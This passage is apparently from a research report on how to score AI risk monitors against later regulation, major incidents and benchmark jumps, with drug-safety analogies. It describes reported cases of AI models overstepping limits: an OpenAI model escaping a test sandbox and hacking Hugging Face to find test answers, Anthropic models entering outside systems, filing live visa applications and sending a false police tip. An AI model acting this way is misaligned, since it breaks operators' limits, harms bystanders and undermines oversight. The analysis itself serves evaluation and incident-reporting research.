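| 2011 | 31 / 62 (50%) | 6 / 75 (8%) | 31 / 37 (84%) |
| 2013 | 33 / 62 (53%) | 6 / 75 (8%) | 33 / 39 (85%) |

More than two fifths of the reactions were in the literature at least three years before the label changed. However, the precision looks high because nearly half of the pairs on the list are real. If only 1% of candidate pairs were real, the 2009 figures for sensitivity and false alarms would give a precision of about 6%.

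The choice of list also affected which alert threshold looked best. An earlier study had tested its method on well-known reactions and required three articles before raising an alert. On the new reactions, a threshold of one article did much better, with an F-score (which combines sensitivity and precision) of 0.65, compared with 0.34 for three articles. Someone who tuned a monitor on well-known reactions would therefore have set the threshold too high and delayed its alerts.

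### Sensitivity, precision and time gained in drug safety

High scores against official information can mean less than they seem to. In *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited*, Scholl, van Hunsel and colleagues (2019) tested the Dutch drug safety centre's usual method on 3,247 pairs of drugs and reactions, counting a reaction as real if the drug's official product information listed it. Sensitivity ranged from 60% to 87% and precision from 93% to 100%, depending on how many reports they required and how slow the reaction had to be.

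At the loosest setting the method had 1,732 hits, a sensitivity of 60% and a precision of 93%. Those figures imply that about 2,900 of the 3,247 pairs, or 89%, were in the official information, so a method that flagged pairs at random would have had a precision of about 89%. The implied false alarm rate is roughly 36%, so the method did better than chance, but by much less than the 93% precision suggests. Scholl and colleagues chose not to compare false alarm rates because they cared most about not missing real reactions.

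Their test also cannot measure lead time, because their data give no dates for the official information, which includes reactions known before the drug went on sale. Hashiguchi and colleagues give dates for three reactions missing from the original labels. In the table, lead time starts at the end of the quarter with the earliest of their three statistical signals, when that quarter's data were complete.

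| Drug and reaction | First signal | Lead over FDA advisory | Lead over label change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telithromycin, liver injury | Late 2005 | Up to 1 month | 5 to 6 months |
| Varenicline, suicidal behaviour | Late 2007 | 1 to 2 months late | Up to 1 month |
| Exenatide, pancreatitis | Early 2008 | 5 to 6 months late | 2 to 3 months late |

The signal for telithromycin looks useful if the outcome is the label change, but it appeared at almost the same time as the advisory. The signal for exenatide, a diabetes drug, appeared only after the FDA had already warned the public. Slow reporting was a major cause of this delay. Hashiguchi and colleagues estimate that if every report had arrived within 15 days of the reaction, the exenatide signal would have appeared in 2005, more than two years before the advisory.

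Three widely publicised drugs can't show how well drug monitors perform in general, but they illustrate why scorers should be suspicious of lead times measured to a formal regulatory action. Harpaz and colleagues warn that the FDA's own inquiries can begin up to two years before a label change, so a monitor that flags a problem 12 months before the change may still be a year behind the regulator.

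### From drug labels to AI rules

Anyone applying this standard to AI must first decide which regulatory acts count. The closest equivalents of a label change are binding acts, such as a law, a fine or a regulator's order to stop doing something. Government lawsuits are a reasonable addition. Letters and inquiries come earlier, but an official can open an inquiry on weak evidence and quietly drop it. It seems best to exclude letters and inquiries from the main score and report a separate score that includes them.

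The scorer also has to fix the list of governments in advance and then collect every qualifying act in a set period, including lesser-known ones that monitors are less likely to have flagged. Some of the drug researchers' filters apply here too. A general statute such as the EU's AI Act matches almost any warning, so only its specific prohibitions should count. An old rule extended to a slightly different product does not count as new, and neither does a copy of another government's rule. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's law on the most advanced models has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. All three would count as one outcome if they address the same risk.

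As with California's chatbot law, the scorer should date an act by the first public step that contains the relevant provision. They can list the adoption and application dates alongside that date.

Negative controls need the most adaptation. A drug might plausibly cause almost any reaction on the list, but shuffling AI systems and harms often produces absurd pairs, such as robotaxis that encourage suicide. Any monitor would easily avoid flagging these, so a list full of them would make every false alarm rate look excellent. Candidate themes from old risk lists, like those described earlier for measuring false alarms, make better controls. Two readers would then confirm that none of the chosen governments had acted on these themes.

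Even if no government has acted on an AI theme, that is weak evidence that the theme is insignificant, since it may merely have been neglected. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Driven Reference Standard for Adverse Drug Reaction (RS-ADR) Signal Assessment*, point out that negatives are harder to establish than positives even for drugs. Of the about 6 million drug and reaction pairs in their collection, 141,729 are positives, only 2,330 are negatives, and almost 98% have unknown status.

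Finally, the scorer reads the monitor's frozen record as it stood 3, 12 and 24 months before the first official step. Later records are unsafe to use because official action attracts news coverage, which leads to new database entries.

A scorer should expect a short list of outcomes, and therefore a wide interval around the monitor's sensitivity. If a monitor flagged 7 of 10 outcomes, its sensitivity would be 70%, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 93%. With 62 outcomes, the number in the drug list, a similar sensitivity would have an interval of roughly 56% to 80%. Harpaz and colleagues drew those 62 from a single year of one regulator's work, and no AI regulator acts nearly that often.

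### The EU ban on nudification apps

The EU's ban on apps that use AI to undress people in photos is a promising case for this method because the harm is specific, the victims are easy to describe, and the law is binding. The ban started applying on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's notice *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban was introduced by the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026.

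The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025 without this ban, which lawmakers added during negotiations in 2026. A scorer who dated the outcome to the bill's introduction, which worked well for California's chatbot law, would therefore date the ban too early.

The theme is much older. It became widely known through the app DeepNude, which Vice exposed on 26 June 2019 and its creator withdrew a day later. In September 2023 more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo found that boys had circulated fake nude pictures of them. Around the start of January 2026, users of X used its chatbot Grok on a large scale to undress women, and some children, in photos.

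A database that relies on the press can't record an app before the press reports on it. If the database's first matching entry concerned one of these events, its lead time was at most the time between that event and the regulatory action.

| First entry concerns | To the bill (19 November 2025) | To entry into force (27 July 2026) | To application (2 December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNude | 2,338 days (76.8 months) | 2,588 days (85.0 months) | 2,716 days (89.2 months) |
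| Almendralejo | About 26 months | About 34 months | About 38 months |
| Grok | None (over a month late) | About 7 months | About 11 months |

These figures are upper limits, not the actual score of any database. Editors sometimes add entries years after the event, so readers of a database that lists DeepNude under June 2019 may have had far less than seven years' notice.

The choice between the last two columns can add 128 days to every lead time, even though the monitors' performance is the same. The application date is the least useful of the three because companies had known about the ban for months by then. A scorer could still use it to mark when people gained protection.

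A matching rule matters here too, because most warnings about deepfakes before DeepNude concerned politicians, or celebrities' faces placed in existing pornography. An app that lets a schoolboy make a fake nude of a classmate has different victims and needs no skill. A rule that requires both a tool that undresses people in ordinary photos and a victim who did not consent would include DeepNude but exclude a fake speech by a president.

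The EU also acted later than other authorities. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites in August 2024, about 62 months after the DeepNude story. If government lawsuits count and San Francisco is on the list, the theme's first outcome comes almost two years before the EU's amendments took effect. A monitor whose first entry dated from 2025 would then score a miss instead of a hit.

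### A breach below California's threshold

A standard built on mandatory incident reports can fail completely. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, already required the largest AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Legislators had justified the law by arguing that prompt reporting is essential if the authorities are to learn of emerging risks (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

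Yet Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Snow's office receives the reports.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons the duty did not apply: it covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Nobody died at Hugging Face, and an analysis for the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

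A scorer who used SB 53 reports as the gold standard would therefore have to record the breach as a non-event. The scorer would count a monitor's warning about models escaping from tests as a false alarm, and the absence of such a warning as correct. The same would apply to the incidents Anthropic and Meta later disclosed, in which models had entered other organisations' systems, because SB 53 did not cover those either.

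Outsiders couldn't use this standard even for incidents above the threshold, because the notice a company must send the state within 15 days is not public. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. If no report is known, it could be that nothing serious happened or that a company kept quiet. Companies do have a reason to comply, because large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

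Other official acts give a very different verdict on the same breach.

| What counts as an outcome | Verdict | Date | Days after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory report under SB 53 | Not significant | None | None |
| Formal letter from several states | Significant | 4 August 2026 | 14 |
| Subpoena from any state | Significant | 21 August 2026 | 31 |
| Subpoena from California | Significant | 30 September 2026 | 71 |
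| Lawsuit by California | Significant | 16 November 2026 | 118 |

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) was among those who signed the August letter, which criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced what seems to be the earliest of these subpoenas. California opened an investigation in September, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them.

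Bonta relied on much older and broader law, so he could sue over a breach that SB 53 did not cover. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) names the state's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisance. Such general laws have no AI-specific threshold, so lawsuits under them can cover harms that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote an AI law. A scorer should therefore collect regulatory actions by subject, not by the statute they cite.

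Bonta's complaint also states that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If that is right, a monitor that relied on OpenAI's public statements could have recorded at most about a third of them. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by the end of September OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models. Evidently, a good deal of activity fell below the legal threshold.

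The threshold may soon change. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published two days after the lawsuit, recommends wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked for a stronger SB 53 in August, although it had opposed the law. If California lowers the threshold in 2027, a similar breach might count as an outcome that year. The number of outcomes would then rise even if models had become no more dangerous. As with the vehicle crash reports, the scorer should apply one definition to every year.

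### Politics, borders and delay

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Eight members of Congress had called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. If he is right, whether the breach counts under a standard based on reports depends on Newsom's decision almost two years earlier.

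This is a serious weakness, and it causes errors in both directions, because governments also act on risks that turn out to be small, as US officials did with swine flu in 1976. The FDA is supposed to have reasonable evidence that a drug causes a reaction before it changes a label, but legislators have no such rule and respond to voters and the press. The amount of news coverage was unrelated to whether the health alarms Mazur studied were true, so a standard that follows coverage will reward monitors for following it too.

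The scorer can reduce the problem by giving more weight to acts that require evidence. A court judgment or a regulator's reasoned order is better than a bill, which is better than a politician's letter. A lawsuit falls in between, because it contains only one side's claims. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, quotes Bonta's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", but Bonta formed that view after the attack. OpenAI replies that he has singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified. Even if OpenAI is right, the theme is still significant, but it would be wrong to conclude that only OpenAI's models are risky.

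It also helps to compare the monitor with a baseline that flags whatever newspapers covered most in the previous year. If official action merely follows press coverage, the baseline will score about as well as the monitor. If the monitor scores higher, the difference is more likely to reflect its skill in identifying risks.

Differences between countries are easier to handle. A scorer can calculate sensitivity separately for each government, or count a theme as significant once any government on a list has acted. The second rule counts more themes as significant, especially when the list is long, because some government will eventually regulate almost any theme. A stricter rule requires two governments to act independently. The nudification theme meets this rule because San Francisco and the EU have both acted on it. On models that escape from tests, most of the American action so far comes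 from states responding to the same breach, so the scorer would have to wait.

Regulatory delay distorts the false alarm rate most. Suppose a monitor had warned in July 2019 that apps like DeepNude would spread, and the scorer allowed 24 months for an outcome. San Francisco sued after five years and the EU acted after seven, so the scorer would have counted a correct warning as a false alarm. An eight-year limit would fix this case, but scorers would then have to wait until 2034 to score a warning made in 2026.

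A partial remedy is to count early official steps, such as letters and inquiries, as provisional outcomes for recent alerts. The letter about Hugging Face took only 14 days. A scorer could later check how many of these steps led to a binding act. If most did, they are a good early substitute for binding acts.

### Incorporation bias

A monitor may also help produce the official action that a scorer uses to judge it, which inflates its score. This is called incorporation bias. Suppose a monitor flags 20 of 100 themes at random. Regulators act on 10 themes without looking at the monitor, and on average 2 of these will be among the 20 flagged. They then act on 5 more themes because the monitor flagged them. This raises the monitor's expected sensitivity from 20% (2 of 10) to about 47% (7 of 15).

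The monitor now has 7 hits among 15 outcomes, a sensitivity of 47%. It also flagged 13 of the 85 other themes, a false alarm rate of 15%. Without the 5 extra acts, both figures would have been 20%. The monitor flagged themes at random, so it looks skilful only because of its influence.

Scholl and colleagues recognise the same problem in their own study, though they think it affected few reactions. A statistical signal may have led officials to add a reaction to the product information, and that addition then counts as proof that the signal was right. Harpaz and colleagues chose not to strengthen their list with evidence from medical articles or side-effect reports, because nobody could then have used the list to test a search of those sources. The later collection by Lee and colleagues combines several sources, including the FDA's reports, so it would be a poor standard for scoring a method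 that searches those reports.

AI monitoring is partly intended to influence regulation. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy. If companies report incidents to California and legislators respond with new rules, those rules aren't independent proof that the reports identified the right risks. Governor Newsom's office links its recommendations to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped from tests. A database that had collected those cases might have influenced the recommendations, but a scorer would need evidence that officials had used it.

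Such evidence is often available. Committee analyses, consultation replies and the opening sections of laws tend to cite their sources, and a scorer can search them for the monitor's name. Suppose a monitor flagged 7 of 10 outcomes, and official papers cite it for 3 of those 7. Leaving out those 3 lowers sensitivity from 70% to 57%, or 4 of the 7 remaining outcomes. It would be fair to report both figures.

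The lower figure is somewhat harsh, since many monitors are meant to prompt officials to act. The 3 excluded acts are good evidence that legislators read the monitor, and the scorer can report them as such, but the scorer needs other evidence, such as a later count of victims, to learn whether the monitor was right about those themes. A citation search will also miss any influence the monitor had through private briefings or through journalists whose work officials read.

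### Where official action works best

Despite its faults, official action is probably the best standard for harms that are slow and hard to count. Incident databases probably miss nearly all unfair loan refusals, for example, but an investigator with legal powers can demand the lender's records and compare thousands of decisions. If the investigation ends in a reasoned order, the scorer has a dated outcome supported by evidence.

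Official action is also the natural standard for monitors meant to predict, for legislators or companies, what governments will do next. The influence of politics on official action is no longer a flaw in the measurement in this case, because readers want to know about the politics too. For example, a company that had stopped offering an undressing feature in 2025 would have cared little whether the EU acted for good reasons.

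Later regulatory action works better as a standard for older alerts than for new ones, and better for finding hits and misses than for counting false alarms. A scorer in 2026 could make a fair attempt at scoring warnings from 2018 to 2021 about facial recognition, deepfakes or automated decisions, since governments have had time to respond. Warnings from 2025 about the most advanced models are much less suitable. The letter, the subpoenas and the lawsuit over Hugging Face all stem from one breach, so they would give the scorer only one case.

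## Later major incidents as the standard

Major incidents are an appealing alternative to official action because they matter whether or not a government responds. But someone has to decide which incidents are major, and there is no accepted rule for doing so. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the 2024 debate over how to define a "serious" AI incident produced no agreed standard.

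### Harm done, harm narrowly avoided and attention

An incident might count as major because of the harm it did, the harm it nearly did or the attention it received.

A scorer who defines major incidents by the harm they caused needs a threshold. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, contains one. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to report events that kill 10 or more people or cause $100 million in damage, as well as some kinds of deception and loss of control. The numerical threshold is high enough to exclude both the Belgian chatbot death and the death of Megan Garcia's son.

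*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes definitions that US agencies published in October 2026, which are useful for classifying harm narrowly avoided. In a "control incident", an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody asked for and that compromise the limits its operator had set. It counts even if nobody outside the developer is affected. A "control near-miss" falls short of that but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

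For attention, the scorer could count news stories or check whether national politicians responded.

Four events show how much the choice matters. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) reports that the property company Zillow took charges of about $304 million to wind down a business that bought homes with the help of an algorithm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes to Google's search algorithms in 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. In 2026, an Anthropic model meant to fill in a practice form instead filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website, but the government processed none of them. The fourth is the breach of Hugging Face.

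| Event | 10 deaths or $100 million | Harm narrowly avoided | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow's losses | Yes | No | Yes |
| Turkish news outlets | Unknown | No | Probably little abroad |
| Visa applications | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Hugging Face breach | No, on the losses known so far | Yes | Yes |

A scorer who considered only harm would keep Zillow and drop the other three cases, at least until someone estimated the Turkish outlets' losses. Scoring by attention alone would drop only the Turkish case, though it may have done the most damage to public life.

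The MIT AI Incident Tracker has a more detailed written rule. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* defines five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 13 types of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and psychological harm. A language model reads the reports in the AI Incident Database and rates every incident on every type. A scorer could call an incident major if it reaches the top two levels for any type.

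With 13 ratings per incident, even a small error rate would add many false entries to the list. If the model wrongly put 1% of its ratings in the top two levels, and the errors were independent, about 12% of minor incidents would appear major. In a database of 1,800 mostly minor incidents, that is more than 200. MIT reports that the model agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but that some misclassifications probably remain. It would be sensible for people to check every incident the model rates as major.

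The scale also rates one incident at a time, so it leaves out harms that build up over many events, such as lost jobs. If a scorer used the ratings to judge the AI Incident Database itself, the database's sensitivity would be 100% by construction, because only incidents in the database have a rating. The scorer can avoid this by applying the scale to events from other sources.

### The Hugging Face breach

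The July 2026 breach is a good test because the companies involved have published a detailed timeline. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the first press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Public at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices AI agents using the internet without permission | No |
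| 11 July | OpenAI's models start running code on Hugging Face's servers | No |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI agent | Yes |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible | Yes |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | Yes |

The known damage was modest. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models it hosts. Yet OpenAI (2026) called the breach "unprecedented" in its first statement and a "warning shot" a month later. A scorer who counts harm would therefore rate the breach as minor, while one who counts near misses or attention would rate it as major.

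The OECD's monitor did well as a record of the incident. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) lists the event under 20 July, a day before OpenAI admitted its part. On the same day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. But both came after Hugging Face had announced the breach, so neither gave advance warning.

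To find out whether anyone had warned of such an event, the scorer first needs to grade warnings as specific, partial or generic. A specific warning would describe an AI agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into another organisation's systems. A partial warning would describe an important part of this, such as an AI that carries out a cyberattack by itself, and include evidence for it. A generic warning would be only that AI might be used for hacking or might escape control.

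| Earlier signal | Date | What it described | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Models that carry out serious cyberattacks or evade human control | Generic |
| "Agentic attacker" scenario | No single date | An AI agent that runs an attack | Generic |
| ExploitGym results | 11 May 2026 | Models that turn known software flaws into working attacks | Partial |
| University of Toronto worm | June 2026 | AI-driven malware that adapts as it spreads | Partial |

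Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, summarises the risks that SB 53 covers, which include hacking and loss of control, but only as items on a list of possible catastrophes. For the second row, eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports Hugging Face's view that the attack matched a scenario security researchers had already discussed. People can easily recall such discussions after the event, so the scorer should want a dated text before giving credit.

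The partial warnings are more impressive. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks based on real software flaws, and OpenAI's models were taking this test when they broke out. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) recounts that the paper introducing the test reported 157 tasks solved by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 120 by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Readers could learn from this that the best models were already capable hackers, but not that one might attack a bystander to cheat on a test. The Toronto researchers showed that freely available models could power a worm, a program that copies itself from one device to the next. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) consider this more worrying than the breach. With the worm, however, people had set out to build an attack.

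OpenAI also cited an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long cyber operations. If the institute published the evaluation before 11 July, it would count as another partial warning.

Suppose one monitor had passed on everything in the table. Its score would depend entirely on the grade the scorer required.

| Grade required | Sensitivity | First match | Lead time to 11 July |
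|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 0% | None | None |
| Partial or better | 100% | ExploitGym results | 61 days |
| Generic or better | 100% | SB 53 | About 285 days |

The vaguest warning has the longest lead time. Grading SB 53 as partial, which is defensible, would raise the lead time for partial warnings from two months to more than nine. Because there is only one outcome, a single specific warning, for example in a developer's safety report, would raise the score in the first row straight from 0% to 100%.

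Specific evidence existed before July, but the public couldn't see it. The OpenAI team's observation in late May came about six weeks before the break-in. Anthropic's models had entered other organisations' systems as early as January, but the company only discovered this when it later reviewed transcripts. No database that relied on public reports could have recorded either. It seems fair to count the breach as a miss for such a database, while noting that it had no access to this evidence.

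The AI Incident Database lists an event dated 17 April 2026 in which hackers tricked Meta's support chatbot into handing over Instagram accounts. A matching rule that required only AI and a security breach would count this as a warning of the Hugging Face breach, even though the July attacker was an AI system rather than people exploiting one. The federal definition of a control incident separates the two by excluding events that an adversary directed.

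### Company filings as a monitor

Two studies from 2026 score a monitoring channel, company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), on far more outcomes. Companies listed in the United States must describe their important risks in these filings, which are easy to score because they are dated, archived and hard to alter afterwards. Both studies use recorded AI incidents of any size as outcomes.

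Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor, along with 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 risk types, such as discrimination or security weaknesses. They then kept the 1,901 incidents involving a company that had made filings both before and after the incident.

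| Was the risk type in the company's filings? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident ("covered") | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither ("missed") | 950 | 50.0% |

The sensitivity of the filings as warnings is therefore about 45%, since companies had already disclosed the risk type for 852 of the 1,901 incidents. Disclosure rates varied widely by type of incident and by company. Companies disclosed the risk type, before or after the incident, for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Tesla had disclosed the risk type in advance for 93% of its incidents, mostly because it had long described accidents involving driver assistance. Amazon had done so for only 8 of its 150 incidents.

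Chincholikar and Chawla worked in the opposite direction, checking whether a company's filings mention an incident after it has happened. They matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 companies and searched each company's main filings from the 12 months after each incident. Only four incidents (1.3%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 3.3%) were identifiable from the filings' descriptions. For three more, the filings reported a legal consequence but did not properly describe the incident. For another 278, the filings contained only general language about the same technology or kind of harm, and for the remaining 22 they contained nothing relevant.

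The four include Zillow's losses and two incidents involving Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business. None of the 57 cases of errors by generative AI appeared in the filings. To check for oversights, Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents that seemed to be missing, and found no further disclosures. They could still have overlooked disclosures for up to about 7% of the seemingly missing incidents, but even then companies would have disclosed fewer than one incident in ten.

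The 45% is the share of incidents whose general type a company had warned about, and the 1.3% is the share that it later reported as events, so the two figures don't conflict. In the larger study, companies themselves reported a similar share, 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. Neither result means that companies broke the law. They have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one wrong answer from a chatbot rarely meets that standard.

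Neither study could score filings on the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was not a listed company. This seriously limits filings as a monitor, since Allmendinger and colleagues link OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

### Why generic warnings match almost everything

In January 2023 Microsoft told investors that "AI algorithms may be flawed". The larger study counts this as a warning of the false statements that its Bing chatbot soon made in long conversations. But Microsoft had used the same sentence in August 2018, so a scorer who accepted it as a warning could credit the company with more than four years of lead time. The sentence names no product, victim or date, so it fits almost any failure of an AI system.

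Allmendinger and colleagues checked how common such matches were. Two language models separately read the warnings behind 94 covered incidents. One judged that 46 of the incidents had a warning that described the harm for the same kind of system, and the other judged that 51 did. Most of the rest had only a general sentence about AI. Together with the study's tests of looser matching, these counts show how sensitivity depends on the matching rule.

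| What the earlier filing had to contain | Incidents flagged beforehand |
|---|---|
| Any harm from AI | 71% |
| The same broad area of risk (7 areas) | 53% |
| The same risk type (24 types) | 45% |
| The same risk type and the same kind of system | About 22% to 24% |

The last row is an estimate from the sample of 94. The difference is even larger in the smaller study, where filings mentioned something related to 93% of incidents, but their language fit both the technology and the harm for 30%.

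*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk in their annual SEC filings rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. These mentions were often generic. Companies have good reason to include them, because the SEC can act against a company that leaves out an important risk, while an extra vague sentence has almost no downside. In Britain, *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski, 2026) found that 41.2% of listed companies' annual reports for 2025 mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% did so with any substance. Just seven of the 9,821 reports in the collection disclosed actual harm.

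This makes the filings' improvement hard to interpret. The share of incidents whose risk type companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but companies added most of the new warnings around the same time, after ChatGPT's release. Only 6% of first disclosures of a risk type came within a year of the company's own incident of that type. Companies seem to have been responding mainly to the general discussion of AI.

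Neither study counts the warnings that no incident followed, so neither can report precision or a false alarm rate. A company could reach 100% sensitivity by listing all 24 risk types every year. One way to detect this is to compare each warning with incidents chosen at random from the whole list. If a warning fits half of them, its fit with the incident that followed should count for little.

### Rare events and diffuse harms

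Major incidents are rare, so scores based on them have wide intervals. In the study of 307 incidents, Chincholikar and Chawla classed 42 as severe. Companies disclosed two of these, counting legal consequences, or 4.8% (interval 0.6% to 16.2%). They disclosed 1.9% of the 215 least severe incidents. Filings may well cover severe incidents better, but the rate for severe incidents would have had to reach about 13% for such a small sample to reliably show a difference.

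Lowering the threshold for "major" produces more cases, but it changes what the scorer is measuring. It may be better to compare two monitors on the same short list. Suppose that, of ten major incidents, both monitors flagged two, the first alone flagged seven, and neither flagged the remaining one. If the monitors were equally sensitive, a result this one-sided would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Ten incidents can therefore be enough to show which monitor is more sensitive, though too few to estimate either one's sensitivity precisely.

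Slow harms are a harder problem because they may never produce a major incident. A scorer can partly correct for this by adding up small incidents of the same kind over a year. A thousand frauds that cost $100,000 each would together meet the $100 million threshold, although none would alone. This works only if someone has recorded most of the small incidents. Nobody has done so for harms such as unfair loan refusals, so an official investigation is a better standard for them.

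### Luck and near misses

Whether a dangerous event becomes a disaster depends partly on luck. Suppose each escape of a model from a test has a 5% chance of causing serious harm. After ten escapes, the chance of at least one serious case is about 40%. A monitor's warning of serious harm from these escapes would then count as a hit about 40% of the time and as a false alarm about 60% of the time, although the warning was equally good in both cases. The models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for test answers, but models with another goal could have used the same access to do much more damage.

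This is a strong argument for counting near misses, and policy researchers increasingly favour reporting them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, including those during training and testing.

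Near misses are hard to define because almost anything "could have" caused harm. Without a strict test, including them would make the list of outcomes as vague as the warnings in company filings. A workable test might require that a model crossed a limit its operator had set, and that only luck or one remaining safeguard prevented serious harm. The Hugging Face breach seems to pass. The 20 visa applications are less clear, since officials would presumably have rejected incomplete forms, and it is hard to see what serious harm could have followed.

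Near misses are also found and reported unevenly. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that the company noticed only in late September and told the police in early October. A company that never searched its records would have had nothing to report. A list of near misses therefore includes more cases from companies that look for them and publish what they find, and a monitor that follows those companies will score well. It is safer to give one score for incidents that caused serious harm and another that includes near misses.

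### When attention produces both the alert and the outcome

If the scorer uses news coverage to decide which incidents are major, a monitor built from news stories, such as the OECD's, will score well even if it has no skill in judging risks, because the same stories supply both the alerts and the outcomes.

The aftermath of the Hugging Face breach also shows that events which become public after an incident may have begun before it. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's admission and named the incident as an example, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Other developers searched their own records and, as Matias and Zhang note, soon found similar incidents that nobody had known about. A monitor that flagged escaping models on 20 July would then appear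 to have predicted a series of later incidents, although Anthropic's had happened months earlier and came to light because of the publicity.

Dating each outcome by when it happened, not by when the public heard of it, removes these false successes. The scorer should also judge the severity of each case from its facts, without knowing how much coverage it received, and look for outcomes in sources that don't depend on the press, such as insurance claims and crash reports. Press coverage will still have some influence, because an insurer may not notice that AI was involved until it reads about a similar case. The scorer can estimate how much by calculating sensitivity separately for incidents that received heavy coverage and those that received little, since a monitor that catches only the heavily covered ones is probably tracking the news.

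## Later benchmark jumps as the standard

Benchmark scores are an attractive standard for judging warnings about what AI models can do, because they arrive sooner than laws and don't depend on news coverage or on anyone getting hurt. New models set records every few months, though, so a high score alone proves little. A fair standard would count only jumps, meaning departures from a trend stated beforehand.

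A model can set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index without jumping above the trend. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did this in November 2025. It scored 153.1 points, slightly below the value of about 154.1 for that date on Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI's o1 set a record that was a jump in December 2024, scoring 142.7 points when the trend for older kinds of model gives about 134.3.

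### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark rarely shows a long trend, because weak models all score near 0% on it and strong ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method that the index uses to join many benchmarks together. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

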